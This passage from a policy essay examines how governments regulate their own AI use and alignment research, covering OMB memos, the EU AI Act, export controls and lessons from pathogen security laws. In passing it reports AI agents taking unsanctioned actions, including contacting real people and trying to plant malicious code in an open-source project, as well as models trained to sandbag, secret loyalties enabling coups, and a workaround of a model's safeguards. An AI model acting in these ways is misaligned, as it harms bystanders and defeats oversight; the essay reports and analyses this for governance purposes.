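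Some alignment methods also make models more useful, as training on human feedback did for chatbots. The proposal acknowledges this and would have states publish such methods without the sensitive details, or accept a small loss. But a method that only improves alignment can still have military value. A general won't use an AI agent that can't be trusted to follow orders, so a method that makes agents obedient could let a rival deploy an army of them.

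The proposal also counts the results of attempts to break a system among the safer things to publish, but those results may explain how to break other systems. For this reason, the designers of DES kept differential cryptanalysis secret for 17 years. A state would probably want to delay publication until it had repaired its own systems and given other developers time to do the same. That would still be far better than keeping the results secret for as long as the DES designers did.

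Despite these objections, the basic argument holds for many methods. If an accident with a rival's AI could harm everybody, a country has a selfish reason to make that AI safer. Publishing state research also makes it a public good. If a government pays for a remedy and keeps it secret, every company and every other country has to pay to develop it again.

Making governments comply would be harder. The proposal includes a legal duty to publish, like the one for audits, because agencies wouldn't publish voluntarily. An independent body similar to NIST would decide what counts as an alignment method. White House officials stopped CAISI from publishing even though it is part of NIST, so the new body would need much stronger protection.

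The proposal also includes international inspections modelled on those for nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the amount with a country's records. But a training method is only information, so a state could publish most of its methods and hide the best one, leaving inspectors nothing physical to measure.

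## Why regulate government AI work, and which rules exist now?

A legislature could impose many rules on its government's own AI work, such as a duty to publish alignment methods. The case for such rules is that governments have powers that companies lack. They can arrest people, stop their benefits and go to war, and AI can help with all three. Governments can also keep their AI work secret, and the officials who write the rules can exempt themselves.

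### AI that does what a government wants

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) thinks governments are too slow to build good AI, but it also worries about how they will use it. Its *Misalignment by design* argues that the greatest danger may be "government becoming more powerful through AI". AI makes it much cheaper to collect information about people, classify them and predict what they will do. Until now, the cost of staff has protected most people from close attention. If an official needs an hour a month to check on one person, watching a million people takes more than 6,000 full-time officials.

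In September 2026 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants in the United States, awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people. According to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, ICE said it would check any use of AI under the contract against its department's rules, but did not say how much of the monitoring would be done by AI.

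CEI's two views are compatible, because a government that can't build frontier models can still buy them. CEI wants the state to stop directing and funding AI development, but it doesn't propose a rulebook for agencies. Ending state direction and funding would do little about an agency that buys a finished product, so someone who shares CEI's fear has good reason to want rules on how agencies use AI as well.

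Governments have also always needed people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak an illegal plan. In a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argued that AI could remove this check. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone who helped build a military system could give it a secret loyalty. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover.

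Alignment research could make such a coup easier, because a model that reliably does what its owner intends will also follow an order that a decent official would refuse. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June memo that left out CAISI, tells agencies to prioritise research on AI's reliability, robustness, "steerability" and "controllability". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues chosen objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct it. This is alignment and control research under other names, and the government chooses the objectives. The memo does say that the research should serve constitutional protections as well as missions.

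The same memo weakens a private check on the state, which is that companies sometimes forbid certain uses of their models. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as referring to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year at a time, including for testing. The order has a reasonable purpose, since an army shouldn't depend on a system that its maker could switch off during a battle. But if companies can't refuse certain government uses of their models, the law has to set those limits.

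Alignment research can also help prevent a coup. A secret loyalty is a hidden behaviour, like the sandbagging that UK AISI's red team trained into its models, so audits like the blue team's might find it. But the blue team did badly, which suggests that auditors would miss many secret loyalties today.

Developers could also train government systems to refuse illegal orders. Somebody would have to check that they did, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that the legislature do it. Congress can't write a complete code of behaviour for an AI system in advance, but it could judge a system's "character" before a major deployment, much as senators question a nominee about past conduct. Legislators would need trustworthy evidence of how the system behaves, which independent alignment researchers could provide.

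### The danger of a state without AI

The main objection to restricting government use of AI is that a government without capable AI cannot supervise companies or keep up with rival states. Vaintrob warns that companies and their AI systems could take increasingly consequential actions that regulators don't understand. Security agencies already depend on outsiders for AI. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the United States did not design this technology and cannot replicate it. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, complains that guidance on public-sector AI focuses mostly on preventing harm and rarely mentions the risk that government will fall further behind the private sector.

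Vaintrob wants agencies to adopt AI steadily now, because those that hold back may rush to adopt it in a crisis, when they have less time to test it. But she does not argue for going without safeguards, and she warns that people who control the government's AI systems could use them to subvert democratic processes.

By her figures, the Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts when she wrote in 2025, so rules that bind only civilian bodies would not cover most of those contracts. She also points out that groups within government that use AI well can take on more responsibilities, even if nobody intends them to gain power. Strict rules for a benefits office and an exemption for the army would strengthen this tendency.

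Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction also distrust governments, because a politician gains few votes by preventing a disaster that is decades away or mostly abroad. Governments regulated civilian nuclear power strictly while they raced one another to build nuclear weapons. The forum essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* gives arguments for and against government control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. If governments controlled AGI, fewer groups would be building it, with fewer chances for a reckless mistake or a malicious order. However, a malicious leader would have far more power, and a race between states could be more dangerous than one between companies.

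These are arguments about whether governments should control companies' AI. A legislature can restrict how the police use AI without giving the police power over anyone else's, so someone who distrusts the state can oppose regulating companies' AI and favour regulating the government's without contradicting themselves.

### American rules for ordinary agencies

The main American rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also known as M-25-21, covers AI that agencies develop, use or buy. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect. According to the full definition in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), a copy of the memo in a database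 of AI laws, the effect must be on at least one of the following:

- somebody's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment or similar programmes
- access to important government services
- health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

An agency has to test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, and monitor it afterwards. It must also train the operators, keep people in charge, let those affected appeal, and take comments from users and the public. If the agency can't meet these requirements, it has to stop using the system.

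Having a person approve each decision does not take a system out of the high-impact category, but calling it a support tool might. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact. Employment is on the list, so the advice depends on the AI's output not being a principal basis for the decision, which is hard for an outsider to check. For example, a manager could interview only the ten applicants a system ranked highest and still describe the system as a support tool.

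Agencies can avoid the requirements in two other ways. A small, temporary pilot is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency should let people opt in or out where possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must give written reasons, renew the waiver each year, tell OMB within 30 days, and publish a summary. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the waivers and the main safeguards resemble those in the Biden administration's memo.

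The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, went further in September 2026 by letting its chief AI officer waive any requirement of the department's own AI directive, including its bans, one of which is on improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop. The officer must document the reasons for a waiver and cannot override laws or government-wide policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. Bowman's complaint still seems fair, because no independent office reviews the waiver and it never has to expire.

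OMB has separate rules on buying AI. Its memo M-25-22 requires agencies to decide early whether they are likely to use a system for high-impact purposes, according to MeriTalk. A December 2025 memo requires the language models that agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" (Government Executive, 2025). It also requires vendors to supply documents about a model's training and risks, and it expires after two years, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

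OMB's rules are weaker than a statute. M-25-21 gives the public no rights, so anyone harmed when an agency ignores it would need another legal basis for a complaint. A president can also replace such a memo without a vote in Congress, as the Trump administration did when it issued M-25-21 in place of the Biden memo.

### American rules for national security

M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding troops. Intelligence agencies also don't have to follow its high-impact requirements. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) used to fill this gap, so either the framework or OMB's memo governed every federal agency's use of AI. The framework banned some uses, singled out others for extra scrutiny and set minimum safeguards, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes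 National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC is a privacy group that campaigns for stricter regulation of government AI.

The framework is no longer in force because Trump's June memo rescinded the Biden memorandum it belonged to, along with the associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the old memorandum burdened the government with "ideological mandates" and left it dangerously dependent on single vendors. The June memo gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a new policy that resembles OMB's civilian rules where appropriate. It is unclear whether they met the deadline. The memo also ordered a classified annex, so outsiders will not see all of the new rules.

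The Constitution and surveillance laws still apply, and so does the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the memo requires the department to update by the same date. The memo also forbids security agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias, or unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. Unlawful surveillance was already illegal, so that part adds little. EPIC objects that the memo hardly explains how agencies should protect people's rights, and that it mentions the privacy of "American citizens" when the Constitution also protects other people in the country.

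### Rules in Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to public authorities as well as companies. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, public bodies will have to consider the effect on people's fundamental rights before using AI to assess benefit claims. But each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, so a government could treat itself more leniently than it treats companies.

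Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including systems used by private contractors. Ordinary policing is not exempt, so if an army gave its surveillance system to the police, the Act would start to apply to it.

Article 2 also contains two exemptions for research. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

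The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has a treaty on AI aimed mainly at public authorities. The treaty requires states to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Britain, the United States and the EU signed it in September 2024, but its duties don't bind a state until that state ratifies it. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and states don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these activities must still respect international law. It also doesn't cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

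Britain has no general law on AI in government. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central departments and some other public bodies to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The record explains what the tool does and how officials use it. The standard is government policy rather than statute, and departments can withhold information for reasons such as national security. The standard makes tools easier to scrutinise but doesn't stop a department from using one. A model that UK AISI uses only in its own experiments would not need a record, because it does not influence decisions about anybody.

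### A model trained to deceive

To see how these rules treat alignment research, suppose a public institute trains a small open model to lie to people who question it. Its researchers want to test whether a detector can recognise the lies. Only the staff use the model, and it runs on the institute's own computers.

If the institute is in the EU, the AI Act imposes no duties on this project because the model exists only for scientific research and nobody has put it on the market. Otherwise, the Act would cover the institute. The Act's ban on AI that harms people through deceptive techniques does not apply to the project either. Other laws still apply, such as data protection law if the training data include real people's messages.

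In the United States, suppose that CAISI does the work. Two exclusions in M-25-21 could cover it:

- The memo does not govern the use of AI for basic or applied research, unless the purpose is to develop a particular application for an agency to use.
- It also does not govern the development of methods for testing AI, if the general public or the government as a whole ends up using them.

The research exclusion is probably enough to exempt the project. Its wording is a slightly awkward fit, because it refers to using AI to carry out research and CAISI would also be creating the AI it studies, but the model is plainly a research instrument. The exclusion for testing methods fits better if CAISI publishes its detector, because it would be hard to argue that the public or the whole government was using a detector kept secret within one office.

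Even if the memo did apply, the model would not count as high-impact, because nobody bases a decision on its lies. CAISI would still have general duties, such as record-keeping. According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, prompting a model does not by itself create a federal record, but relying on the output in official business may. CAISI might therefore have to keep the transcripts behind a published finding.

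The answers change if the institute does something different with the model or the detector.

| Change to the project | EU AI Act | OMB's M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| The institute gives the model to other researchers for free | Probably still exempt | Probably still exempt |
| It tests the model on members of the public who don't know they are taking part | The exemption for research before release no longer covers it | Probably still exempt as research |
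| A ministry or agency uses the detector to monitor its own AI agents | Applies, with the heaviest duties only if the system is high-risk | Applies, with the main safeguards only if the use is high-impact |
| An intelligence agency uses the detector solely for national security | Exempt | Exempt if it is part of a national security system |

The test on the public is the hardest case in Europe. The institute could rely on the other exemption by arguing that the model's sole purpose is still scientific research. But the EU deliberately excluded real-world testing, and a regulator might not let the institute avoid that exclusion by calling the test science. If the lies were likely to cause significant harm, the ban on deceptive techniques could also apply. In the United States, the gap in OMB's memo matters less than it seems, because federal rules on human research subjects generally require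 an ethics board to review such an experiment.

Researchers can also test a model on the public by accident. UK AISI meant its July exercise to take place in a simulated network, but its agents contacted real people. The Council of Europe's treaty deals with this risk best, because it covers testing that could interfere with people's rights even if the researchers didn't intend to test outside the laboratory. But the treaty sets no detailed safeguards, and each state decides how to implement it.

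The detector could gradually become a government tool. The institute might build it to answer a scientific question, then lend it to another agency, which uses it to decide whether an AI agent may control part of a power grid. Critical infrastructure is on OMB's list, so the agency would have to meet the high-impact requirements unless it first ran a certified pilot. The institute's earlier experiments would still be research. A project intended to build a tool for that agency would fall under the memo from the start, even if the experiments were identical.

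Whether M-25-21 applies also depends on where the researchers work. The memo uses a definition of "agency" that leaves out government-owned laboratories run by contractors, such as Sandia. But it does cover AI that others develop on an agency's behalf, so it would probably apply to a tool that such a laboratory builds for the Commerce Department, but not to research that the laboratory starts on its own.

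CAISI could also face a problem if it hired a company to train the deceptive model. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has a new AI contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. It requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to train language models to give accurate answers, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A company hired to train a model to lie could hardly comply. A sensible contracting officer would presumably leave the clause out, or CAISI could rent computers and train the model itself.

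None of the research exemptions depends on how capable the model is. An institute could rely on the same exemptions in the AI Act and M-25-21 whether it trained a small model or a frontier model to deceive people, although the consequences would be much worse if the frontier model escaped or somebody stole it.

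## Would regulation make government alignment research worse?

The research exemptions in today's rules apply however dangerous the model is, so a legislature might reasonably want to narrow them. It could also catch alignment research by accident, with a law written for other kinds of AI. The argument that this would do more harm than good has four premises:

1. Rules cost public researchers time and access to models.
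2. The cost falls harder on alignment research than on other AI work, because regulators can't tell the two apart and alignment research is more fragile.
3. Companies are not slowed as much.
4. Nobody else replaces the research that public bodies lose.

If only the first premise is true, regulation is a burden like any other precaution. If all four are true, a law meant to make a government's AI safer leaves everyone knowing less about how to make it safer, while companies' models keep improving.

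### What security laws did to research on anthrax and Ebola

Rules on AI research are too new for anyone to have measured how much they hinder it, so the best evidence comes from biology. In autumn 2001 somebody sent anthrax spores through the US mail, infecting 22 people and killing five. Congress tightened the rules on dangerous pathogens that October and again in June 2002. According to *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015), laboratories had to register before they could keep any organism that was on an official list, and everyone with access had to pass a security check.

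Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, 2010) looked for signs of damage in the published record by comparing papers on two listed organisms, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unlisted bacterium. They corrected for papers that the laws could not have affected, such as reviews. They then counted authors and institutions, and calculated the number of papers per million dollars of research funding. Morse gives the figures in the first three columns below.

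| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax (listed) | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola (listed) | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

The cost of a paper also rose by half for the bacterium that the laws didn't cover, so the laws can't explain the whole increase for the other two organisms. If the other causes affected all three equally, something specific to the two that the laws covered multiplied the cost by 3.7 for anthrax and by 1.5 for Ebola.

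The laws may not have been the only cause. Morse points out that the study did not consider what kind of research people were doing, or the price of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Funding also rose sharply after the attacks. Some of a sudden increase goes on higher pay for the same specialists, as Goolsbee found with defence research, and new laboratories take years to produce papers. Morse is not a neutral critic, since he worked for the agency that enforces the human-pathogen rules and co-chaired the committee that designed their first version. But his objections are sound, and a comparison of two organisms with one control can't settle them.

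The number of papers rose markedly, and new researchers and institutions joined the field, although many of the newcomers soon left. Some scientists had publicly vowed to stop working on listed pathogens, but CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports that there was no mass exodus and that the US Army became much more collaborative. International co-authorship grew for Ebola research but fell for anthrax research that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria. The laws may therefore have discouraged some work they barely applied to.

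*The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes how agencies added extra, stricter security programmes at government laboratories. They had good reason to, because the FBI identified a researcher at the Army's infectious disease institute as the sender of the anthrax letters (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018, *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*).

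In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Lisa Hensley, a virologist at that institute, recalls getting clearance for its most secure laboratory in about a month in 1998. By around 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months to enter a less secure one for training. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow between 2.4-fold and fourfold during an extra wait of five to eight months, so a researcher hired to study one generation of models would start work on the next.

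Most AI research would escape the worst of this. Anthrax researchers need guards and sealed rooms, but anyone can download a small open model, so restricting access to a public institute's copy would achieve nothing. The comparison with anthrax is much closer for the weights of an unreleased frontier model, but an institute would need strict security for those even without a law, because no company would hand them over otherwise.

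Rules can also change which questions people study. Berger and colleagues interviewed researchers and officials and heard that delays push scientists towards unregulated topics, and that some institutions stop working with listed pathogens altogether. They did not try to measure how often this happens. In a public AI institute, the equivalent would be a team that studies deception only in small models because the paperwork for large ones takes too long. The team would publish as many papers as before, so counting its papers would not reveal the loss.

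In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators still said the government should regulate these organisms.

### Would alignment research suffer more than other AI work?

Alignment projects are often small, and many compliance costs are the same for small and large projects. If registration and legal advice cost £50,000, that would take 11% of an average Alignment Project grant but 0.5% of a £10 million project's budget. A two-person capabilities project would face the same disadvantage, though, because it comes from being small.

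Alignment research depends on few people, so resignations harm it more than they harm ordinary government software work, where a ministry can hire replacements. UK AISI has already lost three specialists to Resolution. A rule annoying enough to make two or three more people resign could end a line of research in a public institute.

Alignment experiments can also look worse than ordinary AI work. Researchers deliberately train models to lie, hide their abilities or pursue bad goals so that they can test ways to detect and fix these problems. A company building a product has no reason to do this, so a ban on training deceptive models would affect almost only alignment researchers. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, raised a similar concern that the pathogen rules might impede research that could protect people from biological threats.

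Regulation would affect theoretical research least. Proving a theorem about debate doesn't require a licence, and no plausible rule on how public bodies develop or use AI would change that.

Regulators need to tell alignment research from capabilities research only if a rule depends on the difference. Most of them probably couldn't do it from a project description, since researchers themselves disagree about what counts as alignment. The pathogen laws mostly avoid this problem by listing organisms, so a scientist working on a vaccine and one working on basic biology follow the same security rules for the same bacterium. An AI rule could likewise depend on how capable a model is, who could steal it and whether it can reach the internet. A small model trained to lie and kept on an isolated computer would then need few precautions, whatever its researchers called the work.

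The pathogen rules also show how regulation can go wrong. The version completed in 2005 imposed the same controls on every listed organism, although some were far more dangerous than others, and legitimate work on the milder ones became difficult. A 2010 presidential order led to a separate top tier of 13 agents. According to The Scientist's *Newly blacklisted pathogens*, this tightened security for the most dangerous organisms and removed some red tape for the rest. Regulators can therefore correct a clumsy rule, but five years would be too long for alignment researchers to wait.

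A rule that prescribes a particular remedy would be more dangerous than one that requires care, because it can direct money and effort to a method that doesn't work. After the July incident, for example, a legislature might have passed a sensible-sounding rule requiring every public body to tell its AI agents clearly which people were real. UK AISI's October experiments suggest that this would not have stopped Mythos 5, but agencies would have spent money complying, and officials might have thought they had solved the problem.

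### Would companies be slowed as much?

Rules that bind only public bodies don't slow companies, so they don't delay more powerful AI or give alignment researchers time to catch up, unless the government is itself building frontier models. A common reply to people who worry about regulation is that it at least provides this delay, but that reply doesn't apply to rules on a benefits office or a public institute.

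Rules on companies are different, and the United States has shown that it can halt a company's AI services overnight. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the order covered the company's own foreign staff and that Anthropic responded by switching the models off for customers. Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses.

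On 26 June the government allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely (Geo News, *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models*, 2026). It had also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

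Companies therefore lost weeks of sales, but the order did not necessarily slow their research much, except for the work of foreign employees. It could have harmed research at a foreign public institute more. On its face, the order covered UK AISI's British staff, and the institute ran its exercise with Mythos 5 in late July. If the controls had lasted another month, the institute would probably have had to run the exercise without Mythos 5, which was responsible for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions.

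### The September request

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and gave access only to approved American organisations, which excluded UK AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

Three weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Sean Cairncross then ran. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose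 story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

It is less clear that the request is why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it was. But when Anthropic first withheld the model, some officials in London only suspected an American request, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays a *Financial Times* report. Anthropic declined to comment but said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access.

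The confirmed loss is small. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not had access to Mythos 5.1 but had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* suggested that the institute might also have missed Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September, but nobody has confirmed this.

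Losing even one model came at a bad time because UK AISI was still trying to explain why Mythos 5 had attacked a stranger's project, and the obvious next step was to test whether its successor would do the same. Developers can also change a model more easily before release than after customers have started to rely on it.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). LBC attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The next day Narayan said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he cautioned that a country that depends on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test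 latest AI models, minister says*.

The September step was a request, not a law, so it is poor evidence that regulation harms alignment research and better evidence of how much damage a government can do without regulating. The request had no published criteria, known deadline or appeal procedure, and UK AISI regained access because a minister lobbied for it. A law could have required the same American review but limited it to, say, 14 days. Without a limit, the wait depends on how quickly American testers work, and CAISI, which might do much of the testing, has about an eighth of UK AISI's budget.

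### Does anyone replace what is lost?

American organisations could test Mythos 5.1 while UK AISI could not, so the model still received outside examination. But their tests could replace UK AISI's only if the results reached the people who needed them. If CAISI studied the model, its findings stayed inside the US government, because officials had told it to stop publishing in June. British ministers and other researchers therefore received nothing to replace UK AISI's testing.

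Other kinds of research are easier to replace. Philanthropists now fund more theory than the Alignment Project did, and company researchers also use small open models for alignment research. If a rule stopped a public institute from doing either, others would probably do much of the work, perhaps a little later. The experience with pathogen research supports this, since institutions entered that field for the first time after the laws passed.

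A body that sees unreleased models from several competing companies would be much harder to replace. A rival company can't get those models, and a non-profit can get them only by agreeing to each company's terms. Together, the four premises are therefore most convincing for testing unreleased models, where delay is harmful and both staff and access are scarce. They are least convincing for theory, which rules would barely affect and others would continue.

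### Making research secret

A government could go further and classify AI research, making it a crime to publish it without permission. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine whether American law would allow this. They don't endorse classification as a priority, but they think some research could help people build dangerous AI, much as nuclear physics helped people build bombs.

Their precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts sensitive nuclear information even when private researchers produce it. Scientific secrecy can work. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues chose not to publish a finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and relied instead on heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

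Classifying university research would raise problems under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. Courts treat an order not to publish as a *prior restraint*, meaning the state silences somebody in advance instead of punishing harm afterwards. Mark and Scher expect a court to presume that such a rule is unconstitutional unless the government shows a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. The government would struggle to show this for a finding that might help somebody build a dangerous system in five years. Company research probably has some protection too, though perhaps less.

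In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a government licence to publish his encryption program. A district court agreed that software could count as speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question is still open for AI models.

These limits do little for the government's own researchers. A state can classify its employees' writing far more easily than a professor's, and has done so for decades, including at GCHQ and Sandia. Classification might therefore keep CAISI from publishing while leaving universities and companies mostly free to do so, because the Constitution protects them better. That would support the claim that rules hurt public research more than private work.

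Classification also requires someone to distinguish alignment research from capabilities research, because an alignment method kept secret protects only the people who know it. Some findings belong to both categories. In its report on the July incident, UK AISI warned the world about a model's behaviour, but it also described how an agent tried to plant malicious code, which a cautious official could have treated as a reason to stop publication.

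### Rules that help researchers

Some rules give public researchers access that they could otherwise only request. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate a model if a company's documents are not enough to show that it complies, or to investigate large-scale risks. The office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, but it must give its reasons and set a deadline. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

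UK AISI is in nearly the opposite position. It has more experience and long-standing relationships with developers, but it can't require access to their models as the EU can. A company also can't withdraw its cooperation from the EU because a politician in another country asks it to. EU evaluators who want to know whether a model deceives its users could make a reasonable case for access, since losing control of a capable model is one of the risks that the law's code of practice covers.

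The power has gaps where alignment researchers most need it. It mainly covers models already on the European market, so it is a weak basis for testing before release. A company could also keep a model out of Europe. The EU could hardly have used Article 92 to examine Mythos 5.1 while only American organisations had it. When the June controls shut out foreign users, the Commission could only say that security was a common concern and that measures should not discriminate against partners. The Act also protects trade secrets, so the AI Office may learn things it can't publish. The power is only a few months old, and nobody can yet judge how much access it will provide.

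The United States took a smaller step on 9 October, when Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. UK AISI's best alignment result began with an incident in its own laboratory, and similar reports from companies would give researchers many more cases to study. The benefit depends largely on whether anyone enforces the requirement and whether scientists at CAISI can read the reports.

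Rules can also come with money. Research on anthrax and Ebola grew after 2002 because funding rose faster than costs. If a rule raises the cost of each finding by half, as the adjusted figure for Ebola suggests, a flat budget buys a third fewer findings, so funding has to rise by half to keep output the same. Legislators also need to pay for compliance separately. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers said they had used research funds for security upgrades that the rules required. Berger and colleagues list dedicated funding among the remedies. A law could fund CAISI's compliance and require it to publish.

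### Three ways to write the rule

The effect on alignment research depends heavily on how a legislature writes the rule. It could choose between three designs:

- Under a blanket rule, a public body needs permission before it trains or modifies any AI model, whatever the purpose.
- A research exemption frees projects from the rule if their purpose is research. The AI Act and OMB's memo both work roughly like this.
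- An exemption with registration and review also frees research, but the public body has to describe each project on a short form. Reviewers from outside the body examine the riskiest projects before they start.

Three projects show the differences. In the first, an institute tests a lie detector on a small open model that it has trained to lie. The second does the same with a frontier model. In the third, a military laboratory makes an agent better at long hacking tasks and calls this research on "controllability".

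| Project | Blanket rule | Research exemption | Registration and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained to lie | Waits for permission | Starts at once | Registers and starts |
| Frontier model trained to lie | Waits for permission | Starts at once, with no outside check | Reviewers check its security first |
| Hacking agent presented as alignment research | Waits for permission, like everything else | Starts at once, with no outside check | Reviewers can question the label and add conditions |

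The blanket rule burdens the honest small project as much as the doubtful military one, while the research exemption exempts both. Because the exemption covers all research, it at least gives nobody a reason to mislabel capabilities work as alignment research. An exemption for alignment research alone would create that incentive, and agencies could easily stretch the term, since a model that completes its tasks more often is also, on some definitions, better aligned.

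Suppose public bodies start 100 projects a year and permission takes 12 weeks. Requiring permission for every project would then cause 1,200 project-weeks of waiting. If every project instead takes a week to register and only 20 need a 12-week review, the total is 340. If nervous officials send half the projects to review, it rises to 700, which loses about two-fifths of the time saved. Berger and colleagues make a related point about biology: somebody has to screen every proposal, and even documenting an exemption takes effort. The registration form should therefore be short, and the list of things that trigger a review should be even shorter.

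The pathogen rules include such a mechanism. Laboratories need approval before they begin "restricted experiments", whose products could be especially harmful. The Federation of American Scientists' page *restricted experiments* mentions four violations, two of which led to fines of between $40,000 and $1 million. For AI, requiring approval in any of three cases would cover most of the danger: the model is at or near the frontier, the experiment gives it open access to the internet or to people who haven't agreed to take part, or the researchers expect to make it much more capable.

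UK AISI's July exercise would have met two of these. A reviewer might well have asked why agents with their cyber filters off needed access to the open internet, and who would monitor them. A review might have prevented the attack on the open-source project, though people would have learned about Mythos 5's behaviour later, perhaps from a simulation or a customer. Prevention would still have been better, because researchers shouldn't rely on strangers to notice malicious code.

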